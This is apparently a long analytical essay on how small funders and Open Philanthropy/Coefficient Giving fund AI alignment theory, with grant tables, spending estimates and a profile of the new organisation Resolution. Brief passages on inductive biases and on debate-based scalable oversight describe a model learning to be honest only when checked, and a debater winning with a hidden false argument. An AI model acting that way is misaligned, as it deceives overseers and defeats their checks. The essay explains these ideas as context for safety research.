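Applicants can wait longer when a funder reorganises. EA Funds stopped making grants for two months in 2025 while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and warned that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, twelve weeks later. One reader commented on the announcement, *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July* (2025), to ask how likely someone applying in June was to hear back by mid-August.

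Full SFF rounds are slower still. Applications for the 2026 main round closed in April, and the fund expected to announce the results in September, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026). Someone who earns $100,000 a year would lose about $42,000 over five months without pay.

Even after the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends a grant, the recipient may have to wait for the money. When the fund announced $34.33 million of recommendations in 2025, it had yet to distribute $18.42 million of unconditional money. Speculation grants, which are advances, had already delivered $6.15 million. Payor's advance was larger than his recommendation, while Wentworth's was 78% of his, Lorell's 57%, CORAL's 36% and Eisenstat's 3%. In the same round, one theorist could therefore be paid quickly and another very slowly, depending on how much a speculator had advanced.

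### Fiscal sponsors and missing employers

The SFF makes many of its grants through a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which a donor recommends gifts. American tax law penalises such funds for paying individuals directly, so a theorist with no charity needs a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor handles the money, takes legal responsibility for ensuring that it serves a charitable purpose, and usually keeps a percentage. The Good Forever Foundation sponsors Payor, and Ashgro sponsored CORAL.

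How sponsorship affects the researcher depends on the arrangement. Some sponsors make a project part of their own organisation and put its staff on the payroll. Others pass the money on to someone who remains self-employed. The SFF's lists include the receiving charity but not the arrangement.

Self-employment is expensive for grantees. An American employee pays 7.65% of an ordinary salary in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the employer pays the same again. A self-employed person owes both halves, which comes to about $14,100 on $100,000 of income instead of $7,650. Some research grants don't count as self-employment income, but grantees have to find out whether theirs does, and they pay the penalty if they get it wrong. They also have to buy their own health insurance and save for their own pension, and they usually have no unemployment insurance if the next grant doesn't come. The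 extra 20–40% that Habryka thought self-employed grantees should get would cover some of this.

Most work visas in the United States and Britain require an employer to sponsor the worker, and a grant does not provide a sponsor. A foreign theorist with a generous award may therefore have no right to stay in the country where their collaborators live.

### The 2023 theorists in later rounds

Six of the seven theory awards in the 2023 Lightspeed round went to people or organisations that might have wanted more money later (the seventh was for a hackathon). Their later SFF recommendations look alarming:

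| Recipient | Lightspeed 2023 | SFF 2024 | SFF 2025 | SFF 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| ALTER | $339,900 | Not listed | $82,000 | Not listed |
| Hebbar | $269,200 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Payor | $266,000 | Not listed | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| Jha | $100,400 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fox | $32,500 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

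Taken literally, the six went from $1.5 million in 2023 to $284,000 in 2025, a fall of 81%. That would be a bad misreading.

Payor kept his $210,000 advance in 2025, so his income from these rounds fell by about a fifth and has since held steady. He may be absent in 2024 only because he still had money from 2023.

ALTER's funding fell from $339,900 in 2023 to $82,000, mostly because Kosoy's team had left and CORAL received its own $140,000. The two together got $222,000, a fall of about 35%. The size of the budget also mattered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that another $15 million in the round would have brought ALTER a further $260,000, for a total of $342,000, slightly more than in 2023. The evaluators still thought ALTER was worth funding, but preferred to fund other things first.

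The other four are harder to trace. Orthogonal, which received Lightspeed's largest award, does not appear on the SFF's lists after 2023. It may have shut down, found other donors, applied without success or made the money last. Hebbar, Jha and Fox may have taken jobs or gone to a university.

Absence from a funder's list doesn't prove that anyone lost their funding. ALTER was missing from the SFF's 2024 list, but that same autumn ARIA's contract began paying for Kosoy's work. The LTFF let grantees opt out of public reports, and 52 of them, with grants worth $1.41 million, did so in 2022 and early 2023. Names also change, as when one award went to "Bos Catalyze Impact" in 2023 and another to "Catalyze Impact" in 2025.

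### Do short grants reward quick results?

Someone whose income ends in twelve months has a strong reason to choose a problem that will produce visible results within ten. But theoretical work can take much longer. Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 and published their main regret bounds in 2025. A researcher on annual grants, each with a 75% chance of renewal, would have about a one in four chance of being renewed five times in a row.

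The best-known theorists don't fit this pattern very well. Wentworth's grants grew even though he hadn't produced the tests and proofs his critics wanted, because funders relied mainly on his reputation. If that put pressure on him, it was to keep publishing ideas that other researchers found interesting rather than to finish a theorem.

But Wentworth kept getting funded. The pressure may be much stronger on someone with no reputation yet, and a theorist who gave up a slow problem after six months probably left no public record of doing so. Payor's 2023 award was for "Alignment Research", and his 2026 award is for the foundations of formal verification, the use of proofs to check that software behaves as intended. He may have moved towards work that funders find easier to value, or he may think it more useful.

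The main defence of short grants is that renewals filter out weak research. Suppose half of new grantees are strong, with a 95% chance of renewal each year, and half are weak, with a 55% chance. The average chance is still 75%. After three renewals, 86% of the strong researchers and 17% of the weak ones remain, so the share who are strong has risen from 50% to 84%.

Short grants favor strong researchers over weak ones only if funders can tell who is strong. If they can't, everyone has the same 75% chance of renewal, and three renewals remove 58% of good and bad researchers alike. Funders of alignment theory can probably tell to some extent. The LTFF relied on references for Kosoy, for example, which can be informative but don't change much from one year to the next. The LTFF also generally gave no feedback to people it rejected, so a theorist who lost funding couldn't easily tell whether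 to improve the work or try the same proposal somewhere else.

Defenders of short grants can also point out that academics put up with postdoctoral posts that typically last one to three years. This is a fair answer to complaints about length but a weaker one to the other complaints, because a university normally puts a postdoc on its payroll, provides insurance and handles the visa, and the postdoc knows from the start when the job ends.

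When EA Funds asked for donations in 2023, it also gave reasons not to donate. One was that small grants support "a culture and community of grantseekers" who might do more good in ordinary jobs. EA Funds considered this a structural problem and didn't expect to solve it.

### Remedies

Joining or forming an organisation is the most complete fix, because an employer with reserves can keep paying someone between grants. ALTER employed Kosoy and could combine money from several funders, and Timaeus went from a handful of regrants to being part of Resolution. But an employer's financial troubles can also affect its researchers, as when ALTER halted projects after FTX collapsed. A small group that wants to grow has the same difficulty raising money as an individual. CORAL tried to raise money for a third researcher and failed.

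Matching pledges are meant to bring in more donors, and the SFF said it wanted them to increase recipients' "fundraising robustness and independence". In 2026 it offered the Topos Institute $643,000, of which $418,000 was a matching pledge, so Topos could receive as little as $225,000. Such an offer may well suit an organisation with time to fundraise. Payor, Eisenstat and Dovetail had no matching pledges that year.

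Faster decisions shorten the wait for funding but don't make the grants longer. The LTFF replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications in 2021, as Bergal and colleagues reported at the time. Lightcone Commons holds a round every quarter, so the average wait for a deadline is six weeks, compared with six months at the SFF. Its first round allowed about two months for decisions, compared with the SFF's five. An applicant who needs money at a random point in the year would therefore wait about three and a half months on average instead of eleven.

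Two-year grants would address that problem directly, and they would cost a funder nothing extra if it was going to renew anyway, though it would lose the chance to stop after a year. Newer programmes mostly have other aims. EA Funds, for example, describes the Transformative AI Fund as a way to support early-stage projects, which is little help to a theorist in the fifth year of a ten-year problem.

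## How much small funders spend on alignment theory

The SFF, Manifund and the LTFF don't publish totals for alignment theory, so any total has to come from adding up grants on their lists. Their theory grants for 2025 total about $3.2 million, with a plausible range of $1.8 million to $5.0 million. Missing records cause some of the uncertainty, but most of it comes from deciding what counts as theory.

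### Rules for the count

A reader who dislikes one of these rules can change it and redo the sums:

1. An award counts if the funder made it in 2025, even if the money arrived later.
2. It counts in full if the recipient mainly does alignment theory.
3. Organisations that mix theory with experiments, training or policy go on a separate list.
4. Each dollar counts once, under the funder that chose the final recipient.
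5. Only the SFF, Manifund and the LTFF count. This leaves out ARIA's support for CORAL.

### The SFF's 2025 round

Eight awards in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table went mainly to theory:

| Recipient | What the money supports | Award | Conditional on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research programme | A theory of concepts as a way of filing information, so that a mind can answer a question by looking up only a few entries | $593,000 | $0 |
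| Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 | $0 |
| Lorell | Natural abstractions, with Wentworth | $230,000 | $0 |
| Payor | Alignment research, following his work on logic and cooperation | $202,000 | $0 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), technical research | Research by a network of people interested in agent foundations | $165,000 | $0 |
| CORAL | The learning-theoretic agenda | $140,000 | $0 |
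| Live Theory | Conceptual work on how AI could help people adapt a theory to each new situation | $128,000 | $70,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | Algorithm design in the same network | $79,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$1,795,000** | **$70,000** |

That is 5.2% of the $34.33 million in the round. The fund says its table lists only "most" of its recommendations, but the listed awards add up to the full $34.33 million, so the table can't be missing a large award to a theorist.

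Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell received 60% of the $1.8 million core total, all for research on what concepts are and when two minds will share them. If the evaluators had not funded that subject, the total would have been about $700,000.

Another five awards went to organisations that do some theory or work close to it:

| Recipient | What it does | Award | Conditional on matching |
|---|---|---|---|
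| PIBBSS | Runs fellowships that bring researchers from fields such as physics and biology into AI safety | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | Studies how groups of humans and AI systems interact, using both theory and experiments | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Topos Institute | Develops modelling tools from category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | Looks for a mathematical basis for metaethics | $85,000 | $0 |
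| ALTER | Works mostly on policy and other subjects since Kosoy's team left | $82,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,107,000** | **$1,342,000** |

With these included, the total rises to $3.9 million, or 11.4% of the round. About $1.4 million of that depended on the recipients raising money elsewhere. PIBBSS and ACS account for over 80% of the increase, so the broad figure depends largely on whether those two are included. ALTER has the weakest case of the five and belongs only under the most generous definition of theory.

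Timaeus, which received $276,000, could have gone on either list because it combines theory with experiments. It appears only in the high estimate below.

### Why MIRI is not on the list

Including MIRI's $1,607,000 would nearly double the core total. A decade ago MIRI would have been first on the list, but by 2025 it had moved away from mathematical research to concentrate on warning the public and governments about superintelligence. That year its president, Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book on the subject.

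MIRI still did some theory. The SFF's table lists MIRI as the recipient of half of Eisenstat's award, but the total already includes that money under his name. If a tenth of MIRI's own award also paid for theory, the total would rise by about $160,000, too little to change the conclusion. All but $215,000 of MIRI's own award was also a matching pledge.

### Avoiding double counting

The table prints speculation grants in brackets beside each award. These are advances that normally come out of the final award, so adding them to the total would count money twice. The eight core awards have $660,000 in advances, and adding these would raise the total to almost $2.5 million. The only extra money is what two recipients kept above their recommendations, which was $8,000 for Payor and $150,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. The money due was therefore $1,803,000 for the core list and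 $2,257,000 for the mixed one, assuming every matching pledge paid out.

Money can also pass through two funders, and counting both the first award and the grants made from it would count the same dollars twice. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes its own grants, and a smaller amount for Manifund. The SFF's 2025 table lists no award to the LTFF, Manifund or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so that year's totals need no correction. Manifund or the LTFF may have spent older SFF money in 2025, but under the fourth rule, that money counts only once, when they pass it on.

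A list of the charities that receive the money also overlaps with a list of researchers, because Ashgro receives the money for CORAL, both AFFINE projects and half of Eisenstat's programme. According to its funding request on Manifund, AFFINE has a core team of three, two of whom also belong to Orthogonal, so Orthogonal's disappearance from the SFF's lists didn't mean that everyone there had left the field.

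### Manifund's share

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every regrant from April 2025 to June 2026 under the heading "2025". Anyone redoing the count has to filter by date. The grants from April to December come to about $1.14 million, and three projects look like theory:

- **Synthesizing Standalone World-Models** received $40,000. It looks for a way to build a model of the world that people can understand, without building an agent to go with it.
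- **The Groundless Alignment Residency** received $15,000 for conceptual work similar to Live Theory's.
- **Acausal research and interventions** received $70,000. Acausal interactions are those between agents that can't communicate but can predict one another's decisions, as in Newcomb's problem.

The acausal project is harder to classify than the others because it involves decision theory, which is part of agent foundations, but also includes plans to influence how AI systems handle acausal interactions. The total is $55,000 without the project (the low figure) and $125,000 with it (the central figure). The high figure of $162,000 also includes $25,000 for PIBBSS, $10,000 for a project on virtue-ethical rationality and $2,000 for seminars on AI with formal safety guarantees.

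By the central estimate, theory received 11% of the regrants, about twice the core list's share of the SFF round. That is more than CORAL's experience on the platform would suggest, but $70,000 of the $125,000 came from one person, Thomas Larsen, a former guest manager at the LTFF. Explaining his support for the acausal project, Larsen wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and all were positive. Theorists' reputations seem to matter to regrantors as much as they did to the LTFF.

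About $4.9 million of Manifund's estimated $6 million in grants for 2025 didn't come from regrantors, and the share of that going to theory is a guess. It could be zero, or it could be 5%, which would be about $250,000. The central guess is 2%, or roughly $100,000, because ordinary donors may be less interested in theory than regrantors.

### The LTFF's share

The LTFF's 20 grants in 2025 totaled only $1.2 million, so a single theorist's stipend could be a noticeable part of the total. Its record from January 2022 to April 2023 is a rough guide to what to expect, but the earlier figure of 2.5% for that period covered only Kosoy, Wentworth and the modularity researchers. It left out several awards that Bergal and colleagues describe.

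One grant was $54,543 for an event for winners of a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the theoretical problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Two others went to Alexander Turner, who had proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power. The fund gave him $31,500 towards a fellowship in 2022 and later approved $220,000 for a year of work on interpretability and shard theory, which tries to explain how training gives an agent its values. Habryka had strongly disagreed with Turner's research direction for most of Turner's career, but thought these were probably among the fund's best recent grants because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected.

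Adding these awards brings theory to nearly 5% of the $13.0 million the fund recommended in that period. In 2025, 5% would be $60,000, or one average grant. The low estimate is that the LTFF funded no theory that year, and the high estimate is that it made four average-sized theory grants, worth $240,000. Readers could improve these estimates by going through EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025 and can be downloaded as a spreadsheet.

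### Low, central and high estimates

| Part of the estimate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight core SFF awards | $1,733,000 | $1,803,000 | $1,803,000 |
| Five mixed SFF organisations | $0 | $1,129,000 | $2,257,000 |
| Timaeus, from the SFF | $0 | $0 | $276,000 |
| Manifund regrants, April to December | $55,000 | $125,000 | $162,000 |
| Other Manifund grants | $0 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
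| LTFF | $0 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| **Total** | **$1.8 million** | **$3.2 million** | **$5.0 million** |

The low estimate leaves out Live Theory's matching pledge. The central estimate counts half of each mixed organisation's award, which is a crude assumption. Counting a quarter instead would lower the total to about $2.7 million.

The total depends most on how the mixed organisations are counted. That choice accounts for about 70% of the gap between the low and high estimates, and PIBBSS alone accounts for nearly a third. Uncertainty about Manifund and the LTFF accounts for less than a fifth. Even with perfect records, the range would still be very wide without a settled view of how to count PIBBSS and ACS.

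Theory received about 8% of what the three funders gave to all causes in the central estimate, 4% in the low one and 12% in the high one. Although these theorists usually got their funding from small funders, those funders spent most of their money on other work.

### Compared with earlier years

The core list grew sixfold in a single year, or hardly at all in two, depending on the year one starts from.

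Only two awards in the SFF's 2024 round clearly meet the core rule: Eisenstat's $103,000 and $197,000 for the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Together they made up 1.6% of the round. The broad count, which adds the Topos Institute, ACS and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, was $630,000, or 3.3% of the round. It also grew about sixfold by 2025.

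The seven theory awards from Lightspeed in 2023, including Orthogonal's advance from an SFF speculator, were worth about $1.73 million. The 2025 core list is worth only 4% more. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) adds nothing to the 2023 core count, though it includes $460,000 for PIBBSS and $69,000 for the Topos Institute.

Counting the grants in that announcement by recipient name can also mislead. It lists $3.2 million for the Alignment Research Center, which would triple the year's core total, but the money was for a team that tested the abilities of AI models. In the second half of 2023, where an earlier advance had already covered a Lightspeed award, the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted the money as Lightspeed's in the total recommended and as the speculators' in the total distributed. A consistent count therefore has to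 use the same total throughout.

The 2024 figure is probably low as much because of timing as because of funders' opinions, since Payor, Wentworth and Kosoy all had recent or imminent money from other sources. The core awards average about $1.3 million a year over the three years, and that average is a better guide to what theorists can expect than either 2024 or 2025. The LTFF was also shrinking. If theory received 5% of its grants, that would have been $250,000 to $300,000 a year before 2025, so some of the SFF's apparent growth only replaced LTFF money.

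### Compared with Coefficient Giving

The central estimate of the three small funders' combined spending on theory is 0.8% of the roughly $409 million that Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, and the high estimate is 1.2%. If Coefficient Giving had given 1% of that money to the same researchers, it would have more than doubled their funding from these sources, based on the central estimate.

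It is less certain whether the core recipients could have used the money well. Most are individuals or very small groups, and several would have had to hire people to spend twice as much.

### How many theorists the money can support

The total depends on how much it costs to fund each theorist. Kosoy's full stipend was $100,000 a year, while the LTFF approved $220,000 to fund Turner for a year. CORAL spent about $400,000 a year with a team that shrank from three people to two, which suggests a cost per person between those two figures, including overheads.

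| Cost of one theorist for a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| $150,000 | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| $220,000 | 8 | 15 | 23 |

A reasonable central guess is that small funders support the equivalent of about 20 full-time theorists. More people than that receive some of the money, because many, like those at CORAL, combine it with other income.

Some of the money also goes to finding and training theorists, which doesn't pay anyone's salary for long. In 2026, AFFINE brought thirty participants to the Czech Republic for a month-long seminar. The retrospective *AFFINE* blames funders and training programmes for pushing newcomers towards problems with quick, visible results. The organisers wanted participants to think about the foundations of alignment instead, and told them they were there "not for anything you can make significant headway on in a month". According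 to one attendee, the organisers still had to tell everyone halfway through to stop trying to produce presentable work.

Participants rated the month-long seminar highly, but that only weakly predicts whether they will go on to research careers, and some wanted to work in governance or communications instead. The core team then asked donors for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare the next seminar. A small grant pays for a lot of work at that rate, but few experienced researchers could afford to accept it.

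### Money the lists leave out

Private gifts are probably the largest gap. Both CORAL and Wentworth have received some, but no public list would reliably include them. Matching pledges give a rough idea of how large they might be. To claim every pledge on the two SFF lists, the recipients would have had to raise about $1.3 million from other donors, most of it for PIBBSS and ACS. Manifund lists a small part of this, a $25,000 gift from Gavin Leech to PIBBSS in December 2025, which may have brought in another $25,000 from Tallinn.

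Since 2024, the SFF's Initiative Committee has also made grants outside the fund's rounds, without applications, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The estimate does not include any grants the committee may have made to theorists in 2025.

If every confidential grant that the LTFF left out of its public reports in 2022 and early 2023 had paid for theory, theory's share of the fund's recommendations would have more than tripled, to about 16%. That upper limit is very unlikely, since a theorist who publishes on a public forum has little reason to hide a grant.

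*Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the following eleven months. Thirteen grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund to leave them out of its reports, and another 25, who received $790,251, asked only for anonymity. A reader can still tell whether an anonymous grant paid for theory, but not whether the same person also received money from the SFF.

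Future spending may be easier to count, because EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area and include confidential grants in the totals. It expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. The reports will help measure spending on theory only if their categories are narrower than "technical AI safety", which would combine theory with experiments.

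## Which alignment theory the largest funder has paid for

Open Philanthropy has funded some alignment theory. By the end of 2025 it had given about $17.7 million to three organisations that did a lot of theory, and in July 2026, under its new name, it committed $160 million to a fourth.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Theory | Link to trained neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016–2020, four grants | $14.6M | Agent foundations | None in the work reviewed in 2016 |
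| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2022, two grants | $1.5M | Explanations of how a network produces its outputs | Direct |
| Timaeus | Probably early 2025 | $1.6M | Singular learning theory | Direct |
| Resolution | July 2026 | $160M | Several kinds | Direct for most, weak for agent foundations |

All of these grants could also pay for other work, so the amounts overstate the spending on theory. The first three organisations received $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, but $3.1 million between 2021 and 2025, or about $600,000 a year. From 2023 to 2025, the main theory awards from the SFF and Lightspeed averaged about $1.3 million a year. Small funders became the main philanthropic source of money for theory only after Open Philanthropy had cut back.

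### MIRI's four grants

Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers and results in 2016. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves. None was about neural networks. MIRI had announced a second agenda based on machine learning that May, but had done too little work on it for the reviewers to assess.

Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research and partly to compensate MIRI's staff for their time. It warned that it probably wouldn't be renewing the grant in two or three years unless the case for the research improved.

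After the favourable review of logical induction in 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. In 2019 it saw the pros and cons of funding MIRI much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

The same committee set the size of the 2020 grant, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). MIRI (2020) announced a grant of $7,703,750 over two years, more than the previous three grants combined. About $1.46 million of this came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI expected Open Philanthropy's support to cover roughly 60% of its budget. This was the largest grant to an organisation known for agent foundations, and it came with almost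 no published argument that the research had improved.

### Theory about neural networks

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and another $1.25 million that November. In explaining the second grant, it emphasised that ARC was looking for techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems and scale up later. ARC also had a team that tested AI models, so some of the money may have gone to that work.

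ARC's theorists want to predict what a network will do by analysing its calculations, without running it many times. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output only when 30 independent internal switches are all on, and each is on half the time. The probability of that output is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Someone who understood the switches could calculate this by multiplication, even though the output would almost certainly never appear in a million runs.

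Real networks are much less tidy than this. ARC has been working on networks with random parameters, and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for them. Paul Christiano, who in 2016 was the most optimistic about MIRI of Open Philanthropy's advisers, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

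Open Philanthropy also lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, about eleven times what the group's first regrantors gave it. Timaeus studies how real networks develop during training, so its link to deep learning needed little argument. The same list includes a grant of unstated amount to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem.

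### The 2025 call for proposals

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) marked eight favourite areas and set a higher bar for three others. Four of the 21 were theoretical or conceptual:

| Area | Priority |
|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure | Favourite |
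| Theory of inductive biases | Ordinary |
| Conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI | Higher bar |
| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | Higher bar |

The favourite is very close to ARC's research. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead a network to learn one rule when several fit its training data. For example, "be honest" and "be honest when someone is checking" fit equally well if someone checks every training example. Once nobody is checking, it matters a great deal which rule the network learned. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that theory could provide warning signs of such failures, or show that some guarantees are impossible.

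Projects had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The 2021 call was stricter and accepted only work on deep learning systems. A theorist like Kosoy could have applied under "moonshots", though she would have had to meet the higher standard. Open Philanthropy said the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew and was not a ranking of the most important ones.

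### Resolution and its grant

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it two weeks later because a formal verification start-up had taken the name about a month before they did. Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. His co-founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus.

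Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution became public in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution says that $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The full amount is 50 times the central estimate of what the SFF, the LTFF and Manifund together gave to theory in 2025, though Resolution will also spend it on experiments, engineers and computing.

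Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It admitted that it might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring, so beginners will still depend on other funders.

One of its main subjects is scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help supervise systems too capable for people to check alone. In a version called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which people, rather than AI systems, debated physics problems. One winning tactic was to make a long, false argument whose flaw neither debater could find, so the honest debater could say that something was probably wrong, but not where.

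Theorists can model debaters with limited abilities and ask which rules would let the honest one win, but nobody has a good answer yet. Even if honesty were the best strategy under some set of rules, training might never lead an AI system to it, so Resolution wants people who study debate to work with people who study learning. It aims for theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, and then for training methods that come closer to meeting those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe.

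### Semiautomated theory and the case for funding it

Resolution uses "semiautomated alignment theory" to mean work divided between a researcher and AI systems. The researcher proposes a definition or a simplified model of the problem. AI systems then suggest conjectures about it, try to prove them, search for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. The researcher looks at which conjectures survive and revises the definition.

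Irving thinks theory suits this better than experiments because a proof can be checked. A sound experiment on today's models may still reveal little about a much more capable one. But a proof about a simplified model can mislead in the same way, so Resolution also wants to test its theories in experiments.

When it launched, Resolution pointed to two signs that AI systems might be ready for this. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, which made automated experiments feasible. AI models had also begun to make progress in mathematical research, most notably by refuting a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Resolution expected its own work to look more like coding with AI agents at first, with people and machines gradually building something large together.

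The Erdős result shows that AI systems can do original mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they can do alignment theory, because the conjecture was already stated precisely. Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour reveals its goals was false as stated, and a current AI system could probably have found the counterexample quickly, but someone would still have to decide which repaired version would be useful for alignment. Resolution itself says that AI systems are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove, and that mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch.

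Automated mathematics still changes the case for funding theory. It weakens the objection that fundamental research takes decades to become useful. Open Philanthropy had already noted in its 2025 call that AI assistants might speed up such research. Automated mathematics also gives theorists a large new expense. CORAL's proposal for a third researcher included no large computing bill, whereas Resolution expects to spend heavily on running AI models and might eventually seek more than $1 billion.

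It is less clear that the money has to go to a large organisation. Resolution says no large organisation for alignment theory existed when it launched. Yet Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's researchers already use AI assistance extensively and that ARC is hiring an engineer to automate more of their work. An independent theorist could work the same way. Resolution answers that developers may keep their strongest models from the public for long periods and share them only with organisations that have good security. This is a serious argument, but it supports shared access for theorists at least as strongly as a single employer.

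### Agent foundations after 2020

Some of Resolution's money has almost certainly reached agent foundations. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start. By September 2026, Resolution had an agent foundations team of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes the work as a continuation of MIRI's. One project builds on Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, and others concern trust and the foundations of game theory. The team also hopes to build on earlier results, including infra-Bayesianism.

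Moskovitz may therefore be funding Eisenstat's research by two routes, since he also supplied most of Eisenstat's 2026 SFF award. Coefficient Giving's staff did not pick Eisenstat in either case. But Resolution named agent foundations among its interests when it launched, before Coefficient Giving announced the grant, so the funder had good reason to expect some of the money to go to that field.

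Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, which is close to what Open Philanthropy's advisers said about MIRI in 2016. He joined partly to find out whether AI systems can speed up the research, and he isn't sure how much they will help.

Theorists outside Resolution may have to wait longer. The grant includes a small budget for regranting, which Resolution plans to use for research elsewhere and for services the field shares. MATS's page *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, where one of the co-founders offers mentoring, lists "launching or revamping our grantmaking" as a possible project, which suggests the regranting programme was still being developed.

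Kosoy's programme may be a second exception, and a more direct one. In its mid-year update, ALTER (2026) reports that money from ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy will support Kosoy's salary and her team until about the end of 2027, nearly a year after the last known ARIA grant runs out. In its accounts from 2025, ALTER had mentioned Open Philanthropy's money only for policy work. The update gives no amount and doesn't specify whether Open Philanthropy paid CORAL directly. If it did, the largest funder has now chosen to support the programme that most people would cite as an example of work it doesn't fund.

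### What the funded theory has in common

Open Philanthropy has funded so few recipients that any pattern is tentative. Since 2021, the best predictor of whether it funds a theory has been whether the theory bears on deep learning. The work of ARC and Timaeus clearly does, as do most of Resolution's subjects, and the 2025 call required at least a plausible connection. MIRI is the large exception from before 2021, and CORAL and Gillen's team are recent ones. A connection doesn't guarantee funding, though. Wentworth and Lorell hope their theorem will help people find human concepts inside neural networks, but Open Philanthropy has made no known direct grant to either of them.

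Resolution's ability to absorb a large sum helps explain why it received so much, but it doesn't explain why others received funding. ARC's first grant was $265,000. The 2025 call offered grants starting at $50,000 and was open to graduate students, and CORAL had only two researchers.

Having a leader with a reputation outside alignment seems to matter more. Irving did early work on training language models from human feedback, and his co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Even MIRI's increase in 2017 depended on praise from a respected machine learning researcher. Kosoy, Wentworth and the members of Gillen's team are best known within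 alignment, and Coefficient Giving reached Gillen's team through Irving.

Checkable output does not explain the largest funder's choices well if it only means correct proofs. MIRI had proofs in 2016, but the advisers mainly doubted that the theorems would matter. Kosoy and Appel's regret bounds are just as checkable. ARC can also compare its estimates with the results of running a network, and Timaeus can look in a real model for the changes its theory predicts. Kosoy's theory cannot yet be tested this way. As AI systems make correct proofs easier to produce, a theorem will be weaker evidence that its author deserves a grant, and funders will have more reason to ask what it predicts about a real system.

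## What the large funder's absence does and does not show

It is tempting to read Open Philanthropy's grant list as a review of the whole field. Someone who doubts mathematical alignment research might argue:

1. Open Philanthropy knew about infra-Bayesianism, the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions.
2. It could have funded them.
3. It funds the work it judges best.
4. It did not fund them.
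5. So it judged them poor.

The conclusion invites a further step: Open Philanthropy's staff are capable and well informed, so the research probably is poor.

### Do the premises hold?

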